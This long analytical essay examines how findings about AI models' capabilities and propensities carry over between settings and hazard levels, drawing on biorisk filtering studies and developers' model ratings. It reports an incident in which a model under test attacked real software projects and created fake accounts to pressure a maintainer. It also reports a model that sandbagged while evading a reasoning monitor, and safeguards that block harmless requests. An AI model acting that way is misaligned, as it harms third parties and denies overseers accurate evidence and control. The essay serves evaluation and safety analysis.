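*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning dangerous facts. The researchers built a filter to remove text about biological threats, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The filtered models knew much less about proxy topics for biological threats. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, even though the filter also removed a significant amount of harmless text, according to EleutherAI's plain-language account of the work (also titled *Deep Ignorance*).

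The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biorisk papers. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such an attack. The filtered models still substantially resisted it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), roughly the text of 2,000 books.

These models have general scores that look normal. In most models, skill at ordinary biology and knowledge of its dangerous parts go together closely, but a rater who assumed the same here would overrate these models.

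However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and a search tool can also add it there. A filtered chatbot may therefore deserve a lower hazard rating without internet access than with a search engine, so a rater has to know which facts the model could look up.

Later studies of models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text found less durable protection:

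- *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that models could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, such as when they generalised between species of the same genus. Simple classifiers could also find signs of dangerous properties in the models' internal activity.
- GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 overview, describes an attack on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Further training on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people partly restored the abilities of concern.
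- In October 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

The difference may depend on how much the remaining data reveals about what the filter removed. A harmless virus left in the data can closely resemble a dangerous relative that was filtered out, whereas ordinary biology text may never mention a particular laboratory technique. None of these studies shows that filtering would work equally well in a much larger language model, which may infer more from the remaining data.

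Restoring the knowledge has also required skill, which AI can increasingly supply. In SecureBio's tests, the helpful-only Astra rebuilt biological AI models from their published descriptions and reached 83% of the originals' performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them outright when the data is public and anyone can download the model. The developer of a closed model can control further training and access to search, so the gap between the model's harmless and dangerous knowledge may last much longer.

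### Specialisation and working context

A narrow program can beat a much more capable general model at the task the program was built for. OpenAI asked Astra to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free and relatively simple design program. Astra won only 11.27% of the comparisons, even though it is among the best models at finding software flaws. Its predecessor, which was worse at hacking, won 13.7%. Other AI models scored the designs, so the results might not match real binding. OpenAI has retired the test partly for this reason.

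Astra did better when it received specialised material. In another test, it used 5,000 labelled examples and a protein model's numerical descriptions of the sequences to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, while a simple method based on a protein model scored 0.288. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Astra's own ability and how much from the examples.

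A hazard rating should therefore cover what a model can do with tools that an attacker could easily add. Astra's poor record against Ledidi is weak evidence of what a user could do by letting Astra run Ledidi.

The working context also matters for routine jobs. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, cited earlier for the defect rates of weak and strong agents, separates its 10,000 test turns by domain and by context.

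| Comparison | Defect rate | Defect rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and healthcare | 41.64% | 41.94% | 0.30 points |
| Baseline context and engineered context | 65.74% | 17.84% | 47.90 points |

A rater who used the average defect rate in finance to estimate the rate in healthcare would have been almost exactly right, but using the rate in the engineered context to estimate the baseline rate would have given an answer wrong by a factor of nearly four, even within the same domain.

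The engineered context combined clearer instructions, more reference information, better-specified tools and stricter guardrails, so the study doesn't show which of these helped most. Every turn contained traps meant to make agents fail, so the failure rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce. The author works for the company that makes the testing software. The agents were older models, the newest being Llama 4 Maverick. Newer agents may cope better with poor instructions, but an employer still has to check this in its own workplace.

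Irrelevant details in a prompt could also affect the quality of a model's work. For example, a model might write less secure code for a payroll program if the prompt mentions that the customer is a weapons laboratory. To test this, researchers would give a model three versions of the same programming tasks, one with a sensitive detail, one with a harmless detail of the same length, and one with neither. Reviewers who cannot see the prompts would then check the code for security flaws. Without the harmless version, the researchers could mistake the effect of any distraction for an effect of the sensitive topic.

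Such a test would need about 1,100 independent programs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flawed programs from 20% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. A demonstration with a few dozen prompts could easily show a large difference by chance or miss a real one.

### Why propensities transfer differently

More ability never makes a task harder, but more of a propensity, such as caution, can. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a model between the two makes the best choice, the 50% chance of $30. A rater therefore can't rank such tasks by the caution they require and assume that a model suited to the top one is suited to all the others.

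Propensities may still carry over between similar tests, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found with their multiple-choice questions. It is less certain that they carry over from answering questions to taking actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare asking a model whether it would copy itself to avoid being replaced with putting it to work as an agent in a company. The model answering the question reads a plain description of the temptation and chooses between two answers. The agent would come across the planned replacement in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to work out for itself that it could make a copy. They acknowledge that the evidence on how far behaviour differs is preliminary.

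Some of that evidence comes from an incident at UK AISI in July 2026. The institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with internet access and with some safety filters off to see what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

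UK AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its ability to recognise the harm did not reliably stop it from attacking.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. The replays were simulations, and the model often reasoned while attacking that its targets were simulated too, so it may have thought it was harming nobody. But they found its justifications for this invalid, and it had attacked real people in the original incident. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

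A model can appear better behaved than earlier models in one setting and worse behaved in another. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A month later, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, but anyone who used the first to predict the second would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

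A more capable model may also show less restraint in ordinary conversation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models on emotional support. Every family of leading models did worst on knowing when not to give advice. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for this fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine qualities fell by 0.32. GPT-5 usually didn't hold back, but it could when instructed. Its score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level, when the researchers told it to listen and not advise unless asked.

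This was an exception, since 25 of the 26 changes between generations were improvements or shifts of no more than a point. AI models also did the scoring, and two judges from other companies measured a recovery less than half as large. Still, the fall shows that a rater can't assume restraint has kept pace with ability, and that an average score can hide the difference.

Jin and colleagues likewise found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56 among hazardous knowledge, resistance to persistent misuse attempts and the severity of harmful answers. They tested just 12 models, so even the highest correlation is not clearly distinguishable from zero, and the study can't establish how closely the three are related. It still gives raters a reason to measure them separately.

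Neither half of the one-way rule is reliable for propensities. A model that behaves well in a routine job may behave badly under greater temptation, as the rule's upward half would suggest. But a model that behaves well in a high-risk test may also behave badly in a routine job, where nothing alerts it to the danger. A single serious attack is a reason to add protections wherever the model has similar tools and goals, but a rater can't infer from it how often the model would attack there.

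### Telling the causes apart

A rater can infer little about the cause of a gap from its size. Refusals lowered Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench by 15.0 points, and when testers told it to underperform on WMDP, its score fell by 15.9 points. To find the cause, a rater has to change one condition at a time and see whether the gap closes.

| Cause | What the record may show | What should narrow the gap |
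|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An open refusal or a blocked reply | A helpful-only version, without filters |
| Missing knowledge | Wrong or missing facts, but sound reasoning | Reference material |
| Specialisation or context | Misused tools or misunderstood instructions | Better tools, instructions or training for the task |
| Propensity | Competent work towards the wrong end | A direct instruction or different incentives |
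| Deliberate underperformance | Mistakes that may look natural | Removing signs of a test, or training on a few correct examples |

In this invented example, a model answers 150 harmless and 150 hazardous biology questions.

| Version | Harmless questions | Hazardous questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Helpful-only | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Helpful-only with reference material | 87% | 82% | 5 points |

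Refusals account for 15 points of the original gap and missing knowledge for about 20. The remaining five points could easily be due to chance. The tester gave the model reference material for both sets of questions, because otherwise a general benefit from having a textbook would have looked like recovered hazardous knowledge.

These results support different ratings for different products. If users can jailbreak the model and it has a search engine, its hazard rating should be based on a score near 82%. Without search or any other way to supply the missing facts, 60% would be a better guide. A hospital virologist who wants to rely on the public version should expect it to score 45%.

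The rater should also count the refusals. If the public version openly refused 20% of the hazardous questions, removing refusals could raise its score by at most 20 points. A 30-point rise would need another explanation, such as extra training that improved the model's knowledge or stopped it from deliberately answering wrongly.

If reference material had not narrowed the gap, the model might have been unable to apply it or unwilling to show that it could. The rater would then run the earlier checks for deliberate underperformance, such as training on a few correct examples. If the gap remained, the rater could base a competence rating on the low score but would still have to treat the hazard as unresolved.

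## Four transfer rules applied to real model ratings

Since 2025, companies have rated several leading models before they had conclusive evidence of what those models could do. Comparing the one-way rule with three alternatives shows how much it would have changed these decisions. The four rules differ in how much a rater may assume without a test:

- No transfer: a finding counts only in the setting where testers obtained it, and every other setting stays unrated until somebody tests the model there. Taken strictly, this excludes even proxy tasks, because a proxy is a different setting from the dangerous one.
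- The one-way rule: findings carry down to lower-risk settings by default, but not up.
- Two-way presumption: the rater assumes that a capability shown in one setting is present at the same level in the others, until the developer produces good evidence against it.
- Ordered transfer: the rater carries a finding over only where evidence already supports an ordering, for example because one task is a necessary part of the other. But if a miss would be very costly, the rater presumes the more demanding capability from success at an easier, related one, and the developer can rebut this.

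The error-cost formula gives "very costly" a definite meaning. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the upward presumption applies whenever the evidence leaves more than a 5% chance that the model has the capability. The first two rules allow a precautionary rating in these cases but don't require one.

### Levels within a domain

OpenAI defines High cyber capability as removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. A model that can do either should also meet the definition of High, so a rater can infer High from Critical without another test.

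OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for High cyber capability because they had become too easy for models, and it rated GPT-6 Astra on harder ones. The no-transfer rule would have required a separate finding of High capability, but the other three rules would let the rater infer High capability from the Critical finding.

Whether a Critical rating implies a High rating in the same domain depends on how the two levels are defined. The inference fails in biology, where High concerns help for novices and Critical mainly concerns help for experts. It is even weaker between domains. The definition of Critical cyber capability doesn't involve handling a virus, so a rater who inferred High biology from Critical cyber would be relying on the labels alone.

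### Precautionary ratings in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. Its policy at the time also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stricter safeguards.

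Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out its planned safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold.

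The no-transfer and one-way rules would have made both ratings optional. Ordered transfer would have required them, provided the chance of the capability was above the break-even point. The two-way presumption would also have presumed the next level up until the companies rebutted it. Anthropic's follow-up assessment served much the same purpose, but without requiring the stricter safeguards in the meantime.

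### GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of strong test results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and monitored the model's reasoning for risky actions wherever Astra worked as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating when it released the model on 3 September.

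The most direct evidence came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra also needed no more than 12 hours to build an attack that raised its privileges on a hardened operating system.

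Applying the one-way rule would have meant the same caution about the browser. Astra's success against the weaker build did not show that it could break into the official release, and another half day of testing settled whether it could.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target. Irregular tested without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. For a hazard rating, Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests outweigh its failures in Irregular's. However, one route to Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes complete attacks on only two. Inferring from those two that Astra could attack many is itself a transfer, and it is reasonable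 only if the other systems have similar defences.

### Astra's biology scores

OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, and it used four tests for each level. In the table of High tests, Astra's scores count refusals as successes. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are smaller, cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

| High test | Threshold | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
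|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 63.11% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 45.37% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 90.00% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 63.46% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and each of the smaller models passed two. OpenAI treats all three models as High. It describes Astra's rating as precautionary and says that studies of people working in real laboratories might eventually change it.

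The Critical tests measure a model's ability to predict how biological changes will turn out.

| Critical test | Threshold | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of gene-therapy virus variants | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 0.529 |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.273 | 0.30 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.463 | 0.43 |
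| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 12.9 | 11.35 |

None of these tasks is dangerous in itself. In the protein test, the model sees laboratory results for about half of 411 mutations in a well-studied human protein and predicts the rest. Someone designing a new pathogen would have to choose among far more possible changes, with much less data. OpenAI therefore reasons that a model that does badly on the constrained task probably can't do the open-ended one.

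This inference makes four assumptions:

- Designing a pathogen requires the kind of prediction that the test measures.
- The dangerous task is at least as demanding as the test.
- An attacker would give the model no more useful help than the testers did.
- The model tried.

The second assumption is the safest. The third is plausible for the virus-evolution test, where Astra could use Python and several specialised biology models. The first is more doubtful, because an expert with a laboratory might make up for poor predictions by testing many variants. The fourth is doubtful for reasons given later in this section.

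The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. A pass would justify a precautionary rating and more tests, but it would not establish that the model could design a pathogen.

The helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, a result the design tests could not have shown. The model's average score was almost the same as its predecessor's (0.728 compared with 0.726), and SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the plan in that answer would work in practice. A rater looking for a single dangerous success should investigate that answer instead of relying on the average.

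### Astra's ability to improve AI

OpenAI rates Astra below High for AI self-improvement, its category for how far a model can advance AI research. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of finding and fixing 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours to days to solve. This was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below the company's threshold for High.

Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI cautions that this does not show Astra could design and run training at the scale of a frontier model. By not transferring the result upward, OpenAI follows the one-way rule.

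A rater could still misuse the downward half of the rule by ranking every Critical level above every High one. Astra's Critical cyber rating would then imply High self-improvement, even though OpenAI's direct tests indicate otherwise. Attacking software and improving AI both require programming, so the cyber result was a good reason to run those tests, but not to assume their results.

### Smaller models in the same family

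In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but adapted the safeguards to each model. For example, only Sol and Terra had new classifiers that monitored their internal activity and could stop a dangerous answer.

If a family of models is ordered by ability, it needs far fewer tests. If the weakest model can do a task, the others can too, and if the strongest can't, neither can the others. Rating three models against two levels in two domains would otherwise take 12 separate findings. If Luna, the weakest, had passed the tests for High in each domain, and Sol, the strongest, had convincingly failed those for Critical, four findings would have been enough to rate the whole family High in both.

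The later GPT-6 results support such an ordering for the two smaller models. Luna scored below Sol on all four High biology tests and did no better than Sol on any of the five cyber benchmarks that OpenAI reports for both. The ordering did not hold on HealthBench, a test of health advice, where Luna scored 54.5 and Sol 53.2.

OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. This relied on the models ranking in the same order on both sets of tests, but the Critical scores do not follow a fixed order. GPT-6 Sol narrowly beat the stronger Astra on two Critical tests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did best on virus evolution. Luna might therefore have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the Critical tests.

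It probably would not have reached a threshold. On every Critical test, the best of the three tested models falls short of the threshold by more than it beats the worst model. In the coronavirus test, for example, the three scores lie within 0.033 of each other, and the highest is 0.287 below the threshold. OpenAI's decision was reasonable because of these margins, not because one set of scores reliably predicts how the models rank on the other.

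Luna's cyber results show why a small model can still deserve a High hazard rating. It built working attacks for 11.6% of the 869 known flaws in ExploitGym, or about 100, but for none of the recently disclosed flaws in OpenAI's newer test. An attacker could use Luna against systems whose owners had not installed old fixes, even though a security firm could not rely on it for new flaws.

### A threshold met by expectation

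Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets the company declare its threshold for automated research met if it merely expects the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic made this declaration on 10 November 2026 in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares.

According to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the decision was based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the report rates one model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

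The declaration is an upward transfer from current models to stronger ones that do not exist yet. Its advantage over waiting for proof is that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Zinner reports that in an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Waiting for an observed doubling would also have made the rating depend on a tiny difference. METR calculated that the private figures behind Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November METR's central estimate was about double the earlier pace,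 with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which still does not prove a doubling.

The declaration's weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, and the filing does not specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when.

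This matters less than it would if Anthropic had declared itself below the threshold, because the declaration it made adds to its obligations. At this level, its policy calls for ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development, with AI systems searching the logs for threats from people and models. But a later decision to withdraw the declaration would need evidence that outsiders could examine.

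### Comparing the rules

The table shows how each rule would have handled these cases. A "finding" is a decision about whether one model reaches one level in one domain.

| Case | No transfer | One-way rule | Two-way presumption | Ordered transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, biology | Extra protections optional | Extra protections optional | Extra protections required; next level also presumed | Extra protections required |
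| GPT-5.6 family, two domains | 12 findings | 12 findings, as no model reached Critical | High for all once one model reaches it; Critical presumed until rebutted | As few as four findings |
| Astra, cyber | Critical protections optional until September; separate High finding needed | Critical protections optional until September; High then follows | Critical presumed once Astra reached High | Critical presumed by August |
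| Astra, biology | Critical left open, as no direct test is safe | Critical left open | Critical presumed from cyber until proxy tests rebut it | Critical presumed from High biology scores until proxy tests rebut it |
| Astra, AI self-improvement | Rated on its own tests | High, if the rater ranks Critical cyber above it | Critical presumed until its own tests rebut it | Rated on its own tests |
| GPT-6 Luna, Critical biology | Left open | Left open | Presumed until tested | Test skipped because of the wide margins |
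| Anthropic, AI research | Not met until observed | Not met until observed | Met, and similar acceleration presumed in other fields | Met by expectation; other fields tested separately |

Ordered transfer comes closest to what the companies did. It differs mainly in biology, where, if the High scores left a large enough chance of Critical capability, it would have required Critical protections for Astra while OpenAI was still testing.

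The two-way presumption would have been the most burdensome rule in practice. Under it, a cyber result would have required OpenAI to apply its Critical safeguards for biology, even though it had little evidence of the capability they guard against. OpenAI was only beginning to prepare those safeguards when it released Astra.

### What each rule encourages developers to test

The one-way rule gives developers a reason to avoid high-risk tests, because a model's success in one raises its rating in every lower-risk setting too. A developer that wants to avoid costly protections could test only in low-risk settings and truthfully report that nobody had demonstrated a dangerous capability.

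Suppose a high-risk test costs 1 unit, protections cost 2 units for each of ten products, and the model has a 30% chance of having the capability. With an accurate test, the developer spends an average of 7 units on testing and protections (1 + 0.3 × 20).

| Developer's choice | Expected cost under the one-way rule | Expected cost under an upward presumption |
|---|---|---|
| No high-risk test | 0 | 20 |
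| Accurate test | 7 | 7 |
| Test that misses half of capable models | 4 | 4 |

Under the one-way rule, the developer saves 7 units by not testing. Under an upward presumption, it saves 13 by testing, since it otherwise has to protect all ten products. These figures include only the developer's costs and leave out the harm to other people from an unprotected model, which is the reason to require the test.

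As the last row shows, a careless test still costs the developer less than an accurate one under either rule, because it finds fewer capabilities that would require protections. An upward presumption therefore needs a standard for the evidence that can rebut it. In practice, the law, developers' own frameworks and reputational risk also push developers to test, and OpenAI ran dangerous-capability tests on Astra without an upward presumption.

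### What should rebut a presumption

A developer should have to show that the probability of the capability is below the break-even point, not just report that the model failed one test. OpenAI had already taken several of the necessary steps for Astra in biology. It tested a helpful-only version, used unpublished data that Astra could not have memorised, and had SecureBio run separate tests.

However, its new Critical tests cover only design, one of five possible bottlenecks that OpenAI lists for an expert developing a biological threat. The others are creative ideas, help in the laboratory, help with operations, and automation. A model's failure on these tests is strong evidence against the whole capability only if poor design would stop an attacker who had help with the other four.

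The rebuttal also depends on Astra having tried to do well on the biology tests. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clean reasoning records therefore add little reassurance that Astra tried on the biology tests, though this result does not show that it held back. Training a copy of Astra on correct answers to similar harmless tasks would provide better evidence.

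When a presumption rests on a forecast, the developer should publish the forecast and say what result would prove it wrong. A forecast of a doubling, for example, should include a deadline, such as one year, because without one it is nearly impossible to rebut.

### When a transferred rating should expire

A finding that a model has a capability can last as long as the model's weights and tools stay the same. A finding that a model lacks a capability is less durable, and a rater should reopen it when the developer trains the model further, adds tools or finds a better way to prompt the model. GPT-6 Luna's exemption from the Critical biology tests should end if OpenAI trains Luna on more biology, even if its general scores stay the same.

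In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues recommend classifying AI systems at set points, from before the main training until after release. This would catch changes that a single assessment before release would miss.

A time limit is useful too, because users keep finding new ways to use an unchanged model. In 2024, after finishing one round of testing three days late, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work that might understate a model's abilities. If models now improve twice as fast, Anthropic would have to return to three months to keep the same margin.

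Precautionary ratings need a different kind of limit, because removing protections on a fixed date would be reckless if it was still unclear whether the model had the capability. The developer could instead set a date for the study that should settle this, and explain any delay. OpenAI first gave a precautionary High rating in biology in July 2025 and was still rating its newest model this way 14 months later. By then it thought two of its four High tests might have become too easy to be informative.

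### The case for precaution

Astra's cyber rating is the best argument for acting before the evidence is complete. OpenAI had stronger security in place for the 27 days between its warning and the confirmed rating. Under the no-transfer and one-way rules, it could have been working with a Critical model under weaker protections during that time. The period before release matters especially for cyber capability because a model can do damage from inside the company's network, as the Hugging Face break-in had shown a month earlier.

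One confirmed warning does not show that most warnings are right, and the biology ratings of 2025 remain unconfirmed. But a warning can be worth acting on even if most warnings are wrong. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, as before, and only one of a company's ten precautionary ratings is correct, the company avoids one miss that would have been more than twice as bad as the nine false alarms combined.

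This defence requires an honest estimate of how much harm a false alarm does and an honest record of which warnings later proved correct. Companies publish the ratings but rarely report later whether they were right.

### The case against over-rating

False alarms from safeguards measurably lower a model's performance. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable and Mythos, with stronger safeguards on Fable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms.

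Safeguards can also hinder people who protect others. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks in which defenders wanted a working demonstration of a flaw to confirm it and decide how urgently to fix it. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused more of the harmful biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did (82.9% compared with 66.2%), but it also failed to allow more of the harmless ones (4.7% compared with 1%).

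Extra safeguards do not always make a product safer. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model that the safeguards redirect users to. A company that sends more requests to a weaker model needs to test that model's defences too.

Most of these drawbacks come from how a company responds to a rating, so it can often reduce them without lowering the rating. OpenAI lets vetted defenders use Astra with fewer restrictions, which raises the completion rate for those demonstrations from 2.4% to 92%. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter but still blocked work in virology and toxicology. A month later, it judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, partly because it was not certain that the model fell short of the next level.

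However, better-targeted safeguards help only people who can get access. A large hospital may pass OpenAI's checks while a student or a small foreign laboratory does not. Caputo and colleagues recommend weighing the benefits of a release alongside its risks, but acknowledge that nobody can yet measure those benefits well enough to compare them reliably. Until then, a company that transfers a high rating to a setting where no one has tested the model should at least count the harmless requests it blocks there.
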